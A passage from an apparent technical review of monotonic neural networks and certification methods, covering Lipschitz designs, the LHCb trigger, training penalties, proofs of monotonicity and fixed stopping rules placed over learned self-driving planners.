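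But such networks can be hard to start training. If every input is positive and the constants begin at zero, every unit in the first layer outputs zero, and small changes to the weights have no effect. Sartor and colleagues therefore removed the restriction on the weights. In their layer, a positive weight *w* contributes *w* × *σ*(*x*) and a negative one contributes *w* × *σ*(−*x*), where *σ* is the activation. As *x* rises, *σ*(−*x*) can only fall, so its product with a negative weight can only rise. The layer is therefore monotonic whatever the weights are.

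### How large a monotonic network has to be

Mikulincer and Reichman proved in 2022 that four layers are enough for any number of inputs if the activations are simple thresholds, and Sartor and colleagues later extended that result to other activations. But a network with few layers can still have many units. The construction in Sartor and colleagues' proof can use one first-layer unit for every pair of training scenes, or 499,500 units for 1,000 scenes. Trained networks don't follow that construction and are usually much smaller. However, Mikulincer and Reichman also showed that for some monotonic functions, a network without negative weights needs a number of units that grows faster than any polynomial in the number of inputs, while an ordinary network needs far fewer.

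Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, proved a more encouraging result about features, the intermediate numbers that a network computes for later use. If a network's features separate a dataset into compact groups, another network can separate the same groups using at most twice as many features, all of which only rise. This works because any smooth function is the sum of a rising part and a falling part, and reversing the sign of the falling part gives a second rising feature.

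In tests on handwritten digits and measurements of dried beans, an unconstrained network's accuracy fell between those of two monotonic networks, one with the same number of features and one with twice as many. But recovering the original function means subtracting one rising feature from the other, so a decision based on the two can still fall as an input rises. The theorem therefore doesn't limit the size of a stopping model whose final score must be monotonic in *p*.

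### Adding a slope that the network cannot cancel

Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021), in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, allow weights of both signs but limit how steep the network can be. They train a network *g* whose slope in each input lies between −*λ* and *λ*, and then add a straight line for every input in the chosen set *I*:

*f*(**x**) = *g*(**x**) + *λ* Σ *x*ᵢ, summed over the inputs *i* in *I*

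For a constrained input, the slope of *f* is the slope of *g* plus *λ*. The slope of *g* lies between −*λ* and *λ*, so the slope of *f* lies between 0 and 2*λ*, and *f* never decreases as the input increases. The added linear term leaves out the free inputs, so the output can rise or fall as they increase. The limit on the slope of *g* is called a Lipschitz bound, and the linear term is a residual connection because it bypasses the network.

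To enforce the limit, Kitouni and colleagues rescale the weights so that the absolute values of the weights leaving each unit add up to at most 1. A change of 0.1 in one unit then changes the next layer by at most 0.1 in total, and the layers together can't magnify a change. A separate factor sets the overall limit to *λ*.

ReLU works poorly in this design because it is flat for negative inputs and weakens the signal at each layer. Kitouni and colleagues instead use an activation called GroupSort, which sorts the values in a group of units, so that 3 and −1 become −1 and 3. They suspected, but had not proved, that such networks could represent every function within the slope limit. *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023) later proved that the design can approximate any monotonic function with bounded slope.

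The designer has to choose *λ*. If it is too small, *p* can't move the score far enough to stop the car. If *λ* is 2, for example, raising *p* from 0 to 1 adds at most 4 to the score, which isn't enough if a green light and an empty road have brought it down to −5. In *Real-time lepton identification at LHCb in Run 3 using Lipschitz neural networks*, Casais Vidal, Richardson and colleagues (2026) choose the smallest limit that keeps the best performance on held-out data. They use the slope limit in networks that identify particles, and they describe no monotonic constraint.

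The designer could also guarantee a minimum effect by replacing *λp* with (*λ* + *m*)*p* in the formula. The slope in *p* would then be at least *m*, so raising *p* from 0 to 1 would add at least *m* to the score.

### The LHCb trigger

Kitouni and colleagues developed their design for LHCb, an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider. Protons collide inside the detector about 30 million times a second, and software called a trigger selects about 100,000 events a second to store. Physicists can never recover the events it discards. One part of the trigger looks for particles that contain a b quark. These particles usually travel about a centimetre before they decay, so a decay far from the collision point suggests that one was present.

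However, the most distant decays in the simulated training data were mostly false leads, such as particles produced by collisions with the detector itself, so an unconstrained network learned to reject very distant decays. The physicists wanted to keep them, because an unknown particle with an unusually long life would also decay far away. They couldn't put such particles in the training data without knowing what they were. A monotonic constraint gave them this behaviour without examples.

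In a simplified test with two inputs, the unconstrained network had an AUC (the ranking measure used earlier) of 0.94, against 0.93 for the monotonic one. The monotonic network kept a smaller share of real decays overall, by a few percentage points, but that share was almost the same for all but the shortest-lived particles. The unconstrained network's advantage is partly misleading, because the test data came from the same kind of simulation as the training data, so rejecting distant decays improved its score.

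*Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system* (Delaney, Schulte and colleagues, 2023) describes the version that LHCb adopted. For decays reconstructed from two particles, the network has nine inputs. Its output must rise with four of them (three measures of momentum and one of distance from the collision), and the other five are unconstrained. In tests on simulated decays of a kind missing from the training data, it kept more of those far from the collision than an unconstrained network of the same size, and did about as well on the rest. It still missed some of the most distant decays, because their unconstrained inputs looked more like background. According to *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025), the new network also performs better than the decision trees it replaced.

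The remaining weakness grew once the collider became busier. Albrecht, Bertolin and colleagues (2026), in *Decorrelation of neural networks from particle lifetimes*, report that the average number of visible collisions per beam crossing rose from 1.1 to 5.3. The software sometimes combined particles from different collisions into a false decay that appeared very long-lived. The network met all its constraints, but for one type of simulated decay, the share it kept fell by about 12 percentage points for every extra 5 picoseconds of lifetime. The constraints couldn't prevent this because lifetime is not one of the network's inputs. The network receives only measurements related to lifetime, and some of those are unconstrained.

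A penalty during training reduced the fall to about 6 points, but it gives no guarantee. A driving system has the same difficulty because it cannot receive the true danger as an input, only related signals such as *p*.

### Boosted trees

A decision tree divides scenes by a series of questions, such as whether *p* is below 0.5, and gives every scene in the same final group, or leaf, the same score. Gradient boosting trains many small trees in turn, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds their scores. If no tree's score falls as *p* rises, the total can't fall either. The software therefore only needs to make each tree monotonic, usually with two rules.

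When the software considers splitting a group by *p*, it works out the best score for each side and rejects the split if the side with the higher *p* would get the lower score. This rule isn't enough on its own, because later splits can undo the order. Suppose the software splits the scenes at *p* = 0.5, gives the lower side −1 and the upper side 1, and then splits the upper side by the traffic light. Half of the upper side's scenes have a green light and fit best with a score of −2, while the other half fit best with 4.

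| Leaf | Without bounds | With bounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *p* below 0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| *p* at least 0.5, light green | −2 | 0 |
| *p* at least 0.5, light not green | 4 | 4 |

Without a further rule, raising *p* from 0.4 to 0.6 at a green light would lower the score from −1 to −2. To prevent this, the software passes bounds down the tree. After the first split, it sets the bound at 0, the midpoint of −1 and 1. No leaf on the lower side can then score above 0, and no leaf on the upper side can score below it. The green-light leaf therefore gets 0 instead of −2, so raising *p* now raises the score. A green light can still lower the score from 4 to 0.

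The midpoint rule is stricter than necessary. A score of −1 in the green-light leaf would also have kept the model monotonic, and is closer to the −2 that fitted best. Auguste, Malory and Smirnov proposed a less restrictive method in 2020.

Boosted trees also change their scores in jumps. In Kitouni and colleagues' simplified test, monotonic trees had the same AUC as the monotonic network, 0.93, but the trees' boundary between accepted and rejected decays was jagged, which can distort later measurements. At the crossing, a small change in *p* around 0.5 could switch this one tree's score between −1 and 4 when the light isn't green. In a Lipschitz network with *λ* = 2, a change of 0.05 in *p* can move the score by at most 0.2.

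### Signals that arrive over time

All of these designs take one fixed list of inputs, but a car receives a new value of *p* many times a second. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* notes that academic work on monotonic networks has concentrated on fixed inputs, while a credit bureau holds a patent on a monotonic recurrent network for credit risk. A recurrent network carries a memory from one moment to the next. In a simple version, the memory at time *t* is

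*h*ₜ = ReLU(*a* *h*ₜ₋₁ + *b* *p*ₜ), with *a* and *b* at least 0

Raising *p* at any past or present moment can then never lower the score. This helps if a parked van briefly hides someone, because earlier sightings still count towards stopping. With *a* = 0.9 and ten updates a second, about 4% of a sighting's effect on the memory remains after three seconds.

But the constraint also prevents some reasonable behaviour. A person who has just finished crossing is probably out of the way, but the earlier sighting can never make the model's score for stopping lower than if it had detected nobody. A designer who wants the car to set off promptly could use a short memory, or constrain only the latest value of *p*, but either choice reduces protection when a person is briefly hidden.

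### Accuracy

Few studies compare a monotonic model with an unconstrained one of the same kind. The table lists Wang and Gupta's two experiments, described earlier, alongside newer ones.

| Task | Source | Unconstrained | Monotonic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passing the bar exam, accuracy | Wang and Gupta, 2020 | 94.89% | 94.97% |
| Credit card default, accuracy | Wang and Gupta, 2020 | 82.02% | 80.86% |
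| Simulated particle decays, AUC | Kitouni and colleagues, 2021 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Reconstructing synthetic images, error (lower is better) | Krasnov and colleagues, 2026 | 5.8 | 12.1 |

Most of the differences are small, except in the last row, where the networks compressed an image of a bright spot into three numbers and then rebuilt it. The unconstrained network rebuilt the images more accurately, but the monotonic network's three numbers matched the spot's true size and brightness much better. Krasnov and colleagues designed these images so that every pixel gets brighter as the spot's size or brightness increases, which favours a monotonic model.

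Krasnov and colleagues also report a much larger advantage for monotonicity, but it is hard to trust. On an artificial function of six inputs, their unconstrained network had a squared error of 16,063, against 0.05 for the monotonic version. The function's values lie between 0 and 1, so a model that always output 0.5 would have an error of at most 0.25. The unconstrained network had evidently failed, and a better-trained one might have done as well as the monotonic version.

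Researchers more often compare monotonic designs with each other. The figures below come from Sartor and colleagues, except the last row, which is from Krasnov and colleagues. COMPAS is a dataset about whether criminal defendants reoffend, and the model must be monotonic in 4 of the 13 inputs. The loan dataset has 28 inputs, 5 of them constrained. Auto MPG is about cars' fuel economy.

| Design | COMPAS accuracy | Loan default accuracy | Auto MPG error |
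| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 68.5% | 63.7% | not reported |
| Min-max network | 67.8% | 64.9% | 10.14 |
| Deep lattice network | 67.9% | 65.1% | 13.34 |
| Non-negative weights, sigmoid | 69.3% | 65.2% | 10.31 |
| Three activations | 69.2% | 65.3% | 8.37 |
| Lipschitz residual | 69.3% | 65.4% | 7.58 |
| Sartor and colleagues' layer | 69.5% | 65.4% | 7.34 |
| Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold network | 69.6% | 65.5% | 6.7 |

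The design in the last row places an adjustable curve on every connection, which an engineer can plot and inspect. Each curve keeps rising because the network computes each coefficient by adding the exponential of an unrestricted stored number to the previous coefficient, and exponentials are always positive. A stopping model would need to constrain some connections and not others, which Krasnov and colleagues leave to future work. Their fuel economy result varied by about 4.2 either way between runs, so it isn't clearly better than the three results above it.

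On COMPAS, the newest designs are only a few tenths of a percentage point more accurate than the simple network with non-negative weights and sigmoids. Runje and Shankaranarayana reported 67.3% accuracy for a network with non-negative weights, 2 points below the figure in the table, so careful training may matter more than the choice of design. The models differ much more in size than in accuracy. On the loan data, Runje and Shankaranarayana's own network had 177 parameters, while a deep lattice network had 29,949.

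None of these tasks involves driving, and most are tabular, with each case given as a short row of numbers that have clear meanings. The networks are also tiny compared with a learned planner. The largest layer in the LHCb trigger described by Delaney and colleagues has 64 units. The designs therefore seem better suited to a small model that decides whether to stop than to an end-to-end planner. The small model would receive *p*, the speed, the distance and a few other signals from the rest of the system.

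## Training with constraints and proving monotonicity afterwards

An engineer can also leave a network's structure alone and discourage wrong slopes during training. Training normally minimises a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the correct ones. The engineer adds a penalty for every sampled scene in which the score for stopping falls as the pedestrian signal *p* rises:

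total loss = ordinary loss + *λ* × average of max(0, −∂*s*/∂*p*)²

Here *λ* is the weight of the penalty and is unrelated to the slope limit in a Lipschitz network. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) averages the penalty over 1,024 random points, with new points drawn at every training step.

Suppose a model has learned the earlier invented score with one extra term at the end:

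*s* = −1 + 3*p* − 4*g* − 2*f* − 3.4*pf*

The extra term makes the effect of *p* depend on the following car, *f*. With a car behind, the slope in *p* is 3 − 3.4 = −0.4, so the system becomes less likely to stop as its confidence that there is a pedestrian rises. If *λ* is 10, a sampled scene with a following car has a penalty of 10 × 0.4² = 1.6. Ignoring the ordinary loss, a training step of size 0.01 then raises both coefficients, 3 and −3.4, by 0.08, and the slope improves to −0.24. A scene with no car behind has a slope of 3 and no penalty.

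The push gets weaker as the slope approaches zero. Suppose the ordinary loss falls by 0.5 for every unit that the slope drops, because the recorded drivers rarely braked with a car behind them. The two effects then balance at a slope of −0.025. Raising *λ* to 100 moves the balance to −0.0025, which is still negative. Liu and colleagues ran into this problem, and found that the penalty always left the smallest slope slightly below zero. Their remedy was to aim for a small positive slope *b*. (The formula they print, with max(*b*, −slope), would ignore slopes just below zero, so it is probably a slip. A penalty of max(0, *b* − slope)² does what they describe.)

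### Regions that the samples miss

The penalty works only near the points where training measures the slope. Monteiro, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *Monotonicity Regularization*, compared penalties at random points, at the training examples, and at mixtures of the two. A mixture is a point on the straight line between two points. For example, mixing a recorded scene at *p* = 0.1 and a free distance of 50 metres with a random one at *p* = 0.9 and 10 metres can give *p* = 0.3 and 40 metres.

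The table shows the percentage of points where the slope in at least one constrained input was negative, averaged over 20 training runs. COMPAS and the loan data appeared in the last section, and the blog data is for predicting how many comments a post will get.

| Dataset and points checked | No penalty | Penalty at random points | Penalty at training points | Penalty at mixtures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
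| COMPAS (13 inputs), random | 55.5 | 0.01 | 6.4 | 0.00 |
| COMPAS, training | 93.0 | 2.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Loans (28 inputs), random | 99.1 | 0.00 | 14.5 | 0.00 |
| Loans, training | 100 | 7.2 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Blogs (276 inputs), random | 76.2 | 0.05 | 3.9 | 0.00 |
| Blogs, training | 78.7 | 78.6 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

On the blog data, the penalty at random points had no effect on the real examples. Real data fills only a small part of the space of possible inputs. If real scenes covered half the range of each input, a random point would land among them one time in 32 with five inputs, but only one in a million with 20. With 20 inputs, 5,000 training steps of 1,024 fresh samples would put only about five points among the real scenes, although Liu and colleagues argue that thousands of such steps cover the space well.

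Penalising only the recorded scenes has the opposite weakness. The slope could remain wrong where a green light, a car close behind and a person in the road occur together, because few recordings combine all three. A small stopping model is an easy case, because *g* and *f* have only four combinations and an engineer can sample each equally often.

Mixtures did best in every row. They reduced accuracy only slightly, although the error on the loan data rose by about 3%, more than chance would explain. But even a rate of 0.00% comes from a sample (10,000 points for the random rows), so it can't rule out a small region with the wrong slope.

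### A penalty based on a trend line

Salim, Yu and Zhao (2025), in *DIM*, describe a recent variant that compares the model with a straight line instead of measuring slopes. For each batch of training examples, it works like this:

1. Fit a straight line to the model's current predictions as the constrained input varies.
2. Sort the examples from the lowest prediction to the highest.
3. For each neighbouring pair, compare the rise in the prediction with the rise that the line would give for the same change in the input.
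4. Square any shortfall and add it to the loss.

They tested the method on ride-hailing trips between 67,498 pairs of districts in Chicago, with inputs such as the density of jobs. They trained four networks with a penalty on each of five inputs, and the squared error fell in 19 of the 20 cases, by up to 36%. (Salim and colleagues write that it fell in all 20, but in their own results one error rose by 2.3%.)

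These gains are probably overstated, because each figure is the best result from five penalty weights, chosen using the test data. For one network and input, the error was 14.4 without a penalty, 12.3 with a weight of 0.2 and 21.0 with a weight of 0.4, which looks more like chance than a steady benefit. The average absolute error, which is less sensitive to large errors, rose in 8 of the 20 cases.

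The method also doesn't enforce the direction that a stopping decision needs. It compares examples whose other inputs may also differ, and because the line follows the model's predictions, it slopes downwards if they do. Suppose one scene has *p* = 0.2 and a score of 1, and another has *p* = 0.8 and a score of −1. The line passes through both points, so there is no shortfall and the penalty is zero, even though the score falls as *p* rises. The method may reduce overfitting, but it doesn't stop a model from learning to treat pedestrians as a reason to drive on.

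### Raising the penalty until a proof succeeds

Liu and colleagues turn the soft constraint into a hard one by adding a proof. They start with a penalty weight of 1, train the network, and calculate its smallest slope anywhere in the permitted range of inputs. If that slope is zero or more, the network is monotonic and they stop. Otherwise they multiply the weight by 10 and train again.

The calculation is possible because a ReLU unit is either off, with a slope of zero, or on, with a constant slope. Here is a small invented network:

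*s* = 3 ReLU(*p*) − 2 ReLU(*p* + *g* − 1)

If only the first unit is on, the slope in *p* is 3. If both are on, it is 1. If only the second were on, it would be −2, but that can't happen. The second unit is on only when *p* + *g* is above 1, and since *g* is at most 1, *p* must then be above zero, which turns the first unit on. The network is therefore monotonic despite its negative weight.

A network with 100 units has up to 2¹⁰⁰ on-off patterns, far too many to list. Liu and colleagues write the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, which combines ordinary variables, such as *p*, with a yes-or-no variable for each unit. Standard software searches for the smallest slope, discarding whole groups of patterns when it can show that none has a slope smaller than the smallest found so far. It can also stop before finding the exact minimum, because showing that the slope is always at least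 0.01 is enough to prove monotonicity.

With 100 units in the first layer, the check took less than 4 seconds on a computer with 48 processor cores. Exact solutions become impractical at around 1,000 yes-or-no variables. Deeper networks are harder to check because the slope depends on combinations of units in different layers, and three hidden layers of 20 units each have 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 such combinations. For these networks, Liu and colleagues therefore check two layers at a time. If every pair of layers is monotonic, the whole network is too. A monotonic network can still fail this check, because two decreasing stages combine into an increasing one, so they also apply the penalty to each pair during training.

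The middle column of results in the table is for a network with the same shape as the certified one but non-negative weights. The last row is for data that combine a chest X-ray with four other facts about the patient, and its parameter count excludes the network that processes the image.

| Task | Parameters | Certified network | Non-negative weights | Deep lattice network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
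| COMPAS, accuracy | 23,112 | 68.8% | 67.3% | 67.9% |
| Loan default, accuracy | 8,502 | 65.2% | 65.1% | 65.1% |
| Blog comments, error | 8,492 | 0.158 | 0.168 | 0.161 |
| Chest disease, accuracy | 12,792 | 66.3% | 64.7% | 65.4% |

The certified networks did best, and used far fewer parameters than the lattices, which had about 28,000 to 40,000. In one certified network, 43% of the paths from inputs to output had a negative product of weights, so the signs of the weights alone could not have proved it monotonic. The X-ray comparison is less fair because Liu and colleagues retrained the image network along with their own model, while the lattice had to use fixed image features. With fixed features, their model's accuracy was only 62.3%. Newer designs that are monotonic by construction have outperformed the certified network on COMPAS.

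Inspecting plots of a network's predictions can't replace the proof. Liu and colleagues trained a network on COMPAS with the penalty alone and plotted its prediction for one defendant as each of the four constrained inputs changed. All four curves looked monotonic, but the network gave a higher risk score to a hypothetical defendant whose constrained inputs were no higher and whose other inputs were the same.

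Polo-Molina, Alfaya and Portela (2024), in *A Mathematical Certification for Positivity Conditions in Neural Networks*, give a proof that also works for smooth activations such as the sigmoid. Liu and colleagues sketch an extension to such activations that approximates their slope with steps. The 2024 proof instead needs an upper limit on how fast the network's slope can change. Suppose the slope in *p* is 0.6 at some point and can't change by more than 3 per unit of distance. Then it must be positive everywhere within 0.6/3 = 0.2 of that point. If such regions together cover every permitted input, the network is monotonic.

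With *p* as the only input, three points at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 would be enough, but the number grows quickly as inputs are added. If every input runs from 0 to 1 and every region has a radius of 0.2, a regular grid needs 7,776 points for five inputs and about 4 × 10²¹ for 20. The method also can't certify a network that is flat in places, because the region around a point with zero slope has a radius of zero. It therefore suits small models whose score always responds to the pedestrian.

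### Correcting the score at run time

Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020), in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, accept that the trained network may not be monotonic and correct its output whenever someone uses it. Suppose that, with the light and everything else fixed, a model's score for stopping is 0.2 at *p* = 0.3, −0.4 at *p* = 0.5 and 0.6 at *p* = 0.8. The car then stops at 0.3 and 0.8 but not at 0.5. The correction replaces each score with the highest score at the same or any lower *p*:

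corrected *s*(*p*, *r*) = the largest *s*(*p*′, *r*) with *p*′ ≤ *p*

At *p* = 0.5, the corrected score is at least 0.2, and the car stops. The corrected score cannot fall as *p* rises, because a higher *p* only adds candidates for the maximum. Sivaraman and colleagues call this corrected function the upper envelope. The lower envelope takes the smallest score at the same or any higher *p*, and is also monotonic. But it would lower the score at *p* = 0.3 to −0.4 or less, so the car would no longer stop there.

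They choose whichever envelope fits the training data better. For a stopping decision, the upper envelope is safer because it can only add stops, though some of these may be false if the high score at *p* = 0.3 was the mistake.

A solver that handles ReLU networks exactly finds the maximum. If several inputs have constraints, it has to search all of them together, because correcting each one separately can leave a model that still isn't monotonic. On a dataset of cars' fuel economy, the correction added a few seconds to each prediction. Searching for the worst violation anywhere in the network took 48.29 minutes for a single input, because the solver had to search over both points of the pair and all the other inputs.

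A few seconds is too slow for a car travelling at 13.4 metres per second. But the constraint at the crossing may apply only to *p*, and the score of a network with one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units has at most 100 bends as *p* changes. The score is a straight line between bends, so its maximum must be at a bend, at *p* = 0 or at the current *p*. About 100 quick evaluations would find it exactly.

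The correction barely affected accuracy in their tests, although violations were common. Up to half of the fuel economy examples had a violation, as did up to 98% of the examples in another dataset.

Sivaraman and colleagues also use violations to retrain the network. For each training example, they find the worst violation on either side, add those points to the training data and train again, for 40 rounds. In tasks that predict a number, the new target for all the points involved is the average of their predictions. In yes-or-no tasks, the added points get the original example's answer. Retraining removed an average of 62% of the violations on test data, so a guarantee still requires the envelope.

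With three constrained inputs, retraining and the envelope together gave an error of 8.81 on the fuel economy data, compared with 9.33 for the original network. Results varied by about 2 or 3 between runs, so the improvement may be due to chance. The Lipschitz design and the layer from Sartor and colleagues later had lower errors on the same data.

Copying the original answer could be dangerous in driving. If the recorded driver drove on at *p* = 0.4 and the worst violation is at *p* = 0.8, the retraining data would train the model to drive on at 0.8 too. An engineer should copy "stop" only to scenes with a higher *p*, and "drive on" only to scenes with a lower one.

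### When two constraints conflict

A car may have to obey a limit on acceleration as well as a rule about pedestrians, and sometimes it can't obey both. At 13.4 m/s, stopping within 15 metres requires braking at 6 m/s². Suppose the engineer has also limited braking to 4 m/s² for comfort. If training penalises the square of each violation equally, the total penalty is lowest at 5 m/s², which breaks both rules.

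| Penalty on the pedestrian rule | Braking | Speed on reaching the pedestrian |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 m/s² | 7.7 m/s |
| Equal to the comfort penalty | 5 m/s² | 5.4 m/s |
| Ranked above the comfort limit | 6 m/s² | 0 |

Tripling the pedestrian penalty gives 5.5 m/s², which is still not enough. Ranking the rules means first satisfying the pedestrian rule completely, then breaking the comfort limit as little as possible, and then imitating the human driver. This is the lexicographic order described earlier, applied to constraints instead of clues.

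In *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning*, Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya (2026) build such a ranking into training. The augmented Lagrangian method gives each constraint a penalty, plus a correction that grows as long as the model breaks the constraint. The model ends up satisfying all the constraints if they are compatible, and otherwise reaches a compromise that depends on the penalty weights. Andrews and colleagues keep the weight on the pedestrian rule at 15 and reduce the weight on the acceleration limit from 5 to about 0.3 over 15 rounds. They prove that the compromise approaches the strict ranking as the ratio between the weights grows, provided the problem is convex (roughly, that averaging two permitted driving policies gives another permitted one).

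They tested the method on a simulated toy car that drives around a closed track with a crossing. In some runs, a pedestrian suddenly appears on the crossing for three seconds. The "expert" that the network imitates is a simple controller, which responds by braking at a random constant rate between 2 and 3, in the simulation's units, and doesn't always stop in time. The network has four hidden layers of 512 units and learned from 1,000 of the expert's drives. It receives the car's position, direction and speed, and whether a pedestrian is visible. Its constraints were:

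- **Pedestrian rule:** if a pedestrian is visible, brake at the required deceleration or harder, with a small margin taken off the free distance.
- **Acceleration limit:** keep the combined acceleration from braking, speeding up and cornering below 2.5.

Andrews and colleagues then let each trained network drive 2,000 times.

| Driver | Runs with a collision |
| --- | --- |
| Expert | 18% |
| Network with the acceleration limit alone | 31% |
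| Network with both constraints at equal rank | 14% |
| Network with the pedestrian rule ranked first | 0% |

With the acceleration limit alone, the network drove worse than the expert it learned from, because it could not brake as hard as the expert sometimes did. When the two constraints had equal rank, it broke both to some extent, as in the calculation for the crossing. Deleting the demonstrations of hard braking would have removed the conflict, but Andrews and colleagues point out that those are the ones that show how to handle an emergency.

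The experiment doesn't include a network with only the pedestrian rule, which might also have avoided every collision. Unlike that rule alone, the ranking keeps the acceleration limit wherever possible, so the car doesn't learn to brake or corner harshly when no pedestrian is there.

The result is also far from a guarantee for a real car. With no collisions in 2,000 runs, the true rate is probably below 0.15% per run, but that limit is higher per pedestrian if only some of the runs included one. Training enforced the pedestrian rule only at recorded moments when someone was visible, so it leaves the same gaps as a slope penalty. The proof doesn't cover the experiment either, because it assumes a convex problem and training a neural network isn't one. The network also always received correct information in the simulation about whether a pedestrian was visible.

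### Why monotonicity makes proofs cheaper

The required deceleration *v*²/(2*d*) rises with speed and falls with distance. Take every scene with a speed between 12 and 14 m/s and a free distance between 25 and 30 metres. The least demanding scene is at 12 m/s and 30 metres, where the car must brake at 2.4 m/s². The most demanding is at 14 m/s and 25 metres, where it must brake at 3.9 m/s². Two calculations therefore cover infinitely many scenes. In general, if a function rises with every input, its values at the lowest and highest corners of a box bound its value everywhere inside:

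*F*(lowest corner) ≤ *F*(*x*) ≤ *F*(highest corner)

(For an input with the opposite effect, such as distance here, swap its two ends.)

A system that always brakes at the rate for the most demanding corner never brakes too gently, but it may brake up to 1.5 m/s² harder than necessary. Smaller boxes reduce this excess. If the engineer halves both ranges, the required braking in the box with the slowest speeds and longest distances ranges from 2.4 to 3.1 m/s², so the excess there is at most 0.7 m/s².

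Corner checks can also prove an override. Suppose the car must stop whenever *p* is at least 0.6, the free distance is at most 30 metres and the speed is between 10 and 15 m/s. If a proof has already shown that the score never falls when *p* rises or the distance shrinks, those two inputs only need checking at *p* = 0.6 and 30 metres. The score may rise or fall with speed, but suppose a separate proof shows that it changes by at most 0.5 for each m/s. For each of the four combinations of the light and the following car, an engineer can then check 26 speeds, 0.2 m/s apart, and require a score above 0.05. Every speed in the range is within 0.1 m/s of a checked speed, so its score can be at most 0.05 lower.

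That makes 104 evaluations. Without monotonicity, a grid of 41 values of *p* and 61 distances would raise the total to about 260,000, and the engineer would also need limits on those two slopes.

Alavi and colleagues use corners to prove safety over time for systems with monotone dynamics. In such a system, raising any part of the present state never lowers any part of the next state. On a motorway divided into sections, for example, more cars in one section now never lead to fewer cars in any section at the next moment. This differs from the monotonicity of a stopping decision, which concerns how one output responds to its inputs at a single moment.

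To prove that no section ever becomes too crowded, Alavi and colleagues train a monotonic network to act as a barrier certificate. This is a function *B* that is low for every starting state and high for every unsafe one. If a state with a low value of *B* can only lead to another with a low value, the system can never become unsafe. In the simplest version, they check the last condition on a box as follows:

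1. Evaluate *B* at the lowest corner. If it is already above the permitted level, it is above that level everywhere in the box, and there is nothing to prove.
2. Otherwise, simulate one step from the highest corner and check that *B* is still within the permitted level.

Every state in the box leads to a next state no higher than the one reached from the highest corner. Since *B* is monotonic, its value at any of these next states is no larger than at the one reached from that corner.

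For the 1,000-section motorway, the proof took 542 seconds and 151,001 calls to the simulator. For a network of 13,659 oscillators, based on a model of an electricity grid, it took 787 seconds and 13,666 calls. Two competing methods failed on both, either running out of memory or finding no certificate within 12 hours. But the number of boxes can grow quickly. One example with only two variables began with four boxes and needed 103,000 before the proof succeeded.

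Alavi and colleagues assume, usually on physical grounds, rather than prove that the dynamics are monotone. They also require an unsafe state to stay unsafe when any of its variables increases. This requirement fits overcrowded roads, and it could fit a rule against passing a stop line, because a car past the line is still past it when it is further forward.

The monotone dynamics are harder to obtain for a car that brakes for pedestrians. Take two such cars at 10 m/s, one 15 metres from an occupied crossing and the other 60 metres away. The nearer car is further along the road, so it has the higher state, and monotone dynamics would require it to stay at least as fast as the other car. Instead, it sensibly brakes harder because it is closer to the crossing, and soon becomes the slower of the two. Alavi and colleagues note that any system can become part of a larger monotone one, which separates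 influences that push in opposite directions. The systems in their experiments were already monotone, but a braking car would need this extra step before their method could certify it.

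## Fixed stopping rules placed over a learned planner

A fixed rule layer is hand-written code between a learned planner and the car's controls. It checks each plan before the car carries it out, and either passes the plan on or replaces it. Engineers can use it even when they can't prove anything about a large planner itself. The layer doesn't depend on how the planner works, so they can retrain the planner without proving the rule again.

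Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argue in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that test driving is an impractical way to show that a self-driving car is safe enough. They worked at Mobileye, which sells driving systems. They estimate that human drivers in the United States cause about one fatal accident per million hours, and that the public will expect machines to do a thousand times better. Showing this by driving would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, and would have to start again after any change to the planning software. A proof about a short rule avoids this testing, although it assumes that the sensors detect the scene correctly.

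### One control cycle

Suppose the light is green, the car is travelling at 13.4 m/s, and someone is standing on the crossing with 30 metres of free distance. One cycle works like this:

1. **Plan.** The learned planner proposes to keep its speed.
2. **Measure.** The rule layer reads the car's speed and the free distance to the nearest person whom the detector has reported in the path.
3. **Calculate.** It works out how much distance the car needs to stop, which is about 33 metres here.
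4. **Compare.** The car needs more distance than it has, and the plan doesn't brake, so the plan fails.
5. **Replace.** The layer substitutes a plan that brakes at 4 m/s² or more and sends it to the controls.

The cycle then starts again with new readings. The traffic light appears in none of these steps, which makes the rule an override.

With 40 metres free, the same plan would pass. The planner could still slow down, but if it didn't, the layer would take over about half a second later. The rule therefore sets the latest moment for braking, and braking earlier is usually more comfortable.

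*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) describes a layer of fixed checks on a learned planner, built at Toyota's self-driving division and tested in San Francisco. The layer rejects a plan that exceeds limits on acceleration, steering or jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes). It also rejects a plan that runs a red light or stop sign, violates a right of way, leaves the drivable surface, or overlaps or comes too close to the predicted positions of other road users. When a plan fails, the layer generates simple alternatives, such as keeping a steady speed, keeping a distance or making an emergency stop. It runs the same checks on each alternative and picks the one most like the learned plan.

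### The stopping distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The 33 metres come from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the set of rules that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed. They wrote the formula for a car following another car. For a stationary obstacle, it becomes

*d*ₘᵢₙ = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / (2*b*)

Here *v* is the car's speed and *ρ* is its response time. The car might accelerate at up to *a* during the response time, and then it brakes at *b* or harder. The first two terms give the distance the car covers before it brakes, and the last term gives the braking distance from the higher speed it may have reached by then. With *v* = 13.4 m/s, *ρ* = 0.5 s, *a* = 2 m/s² and *b* = 4 m/s², the terms are 6.7, 0.25 and 25.9 metres, which add up to 32.9 metres.

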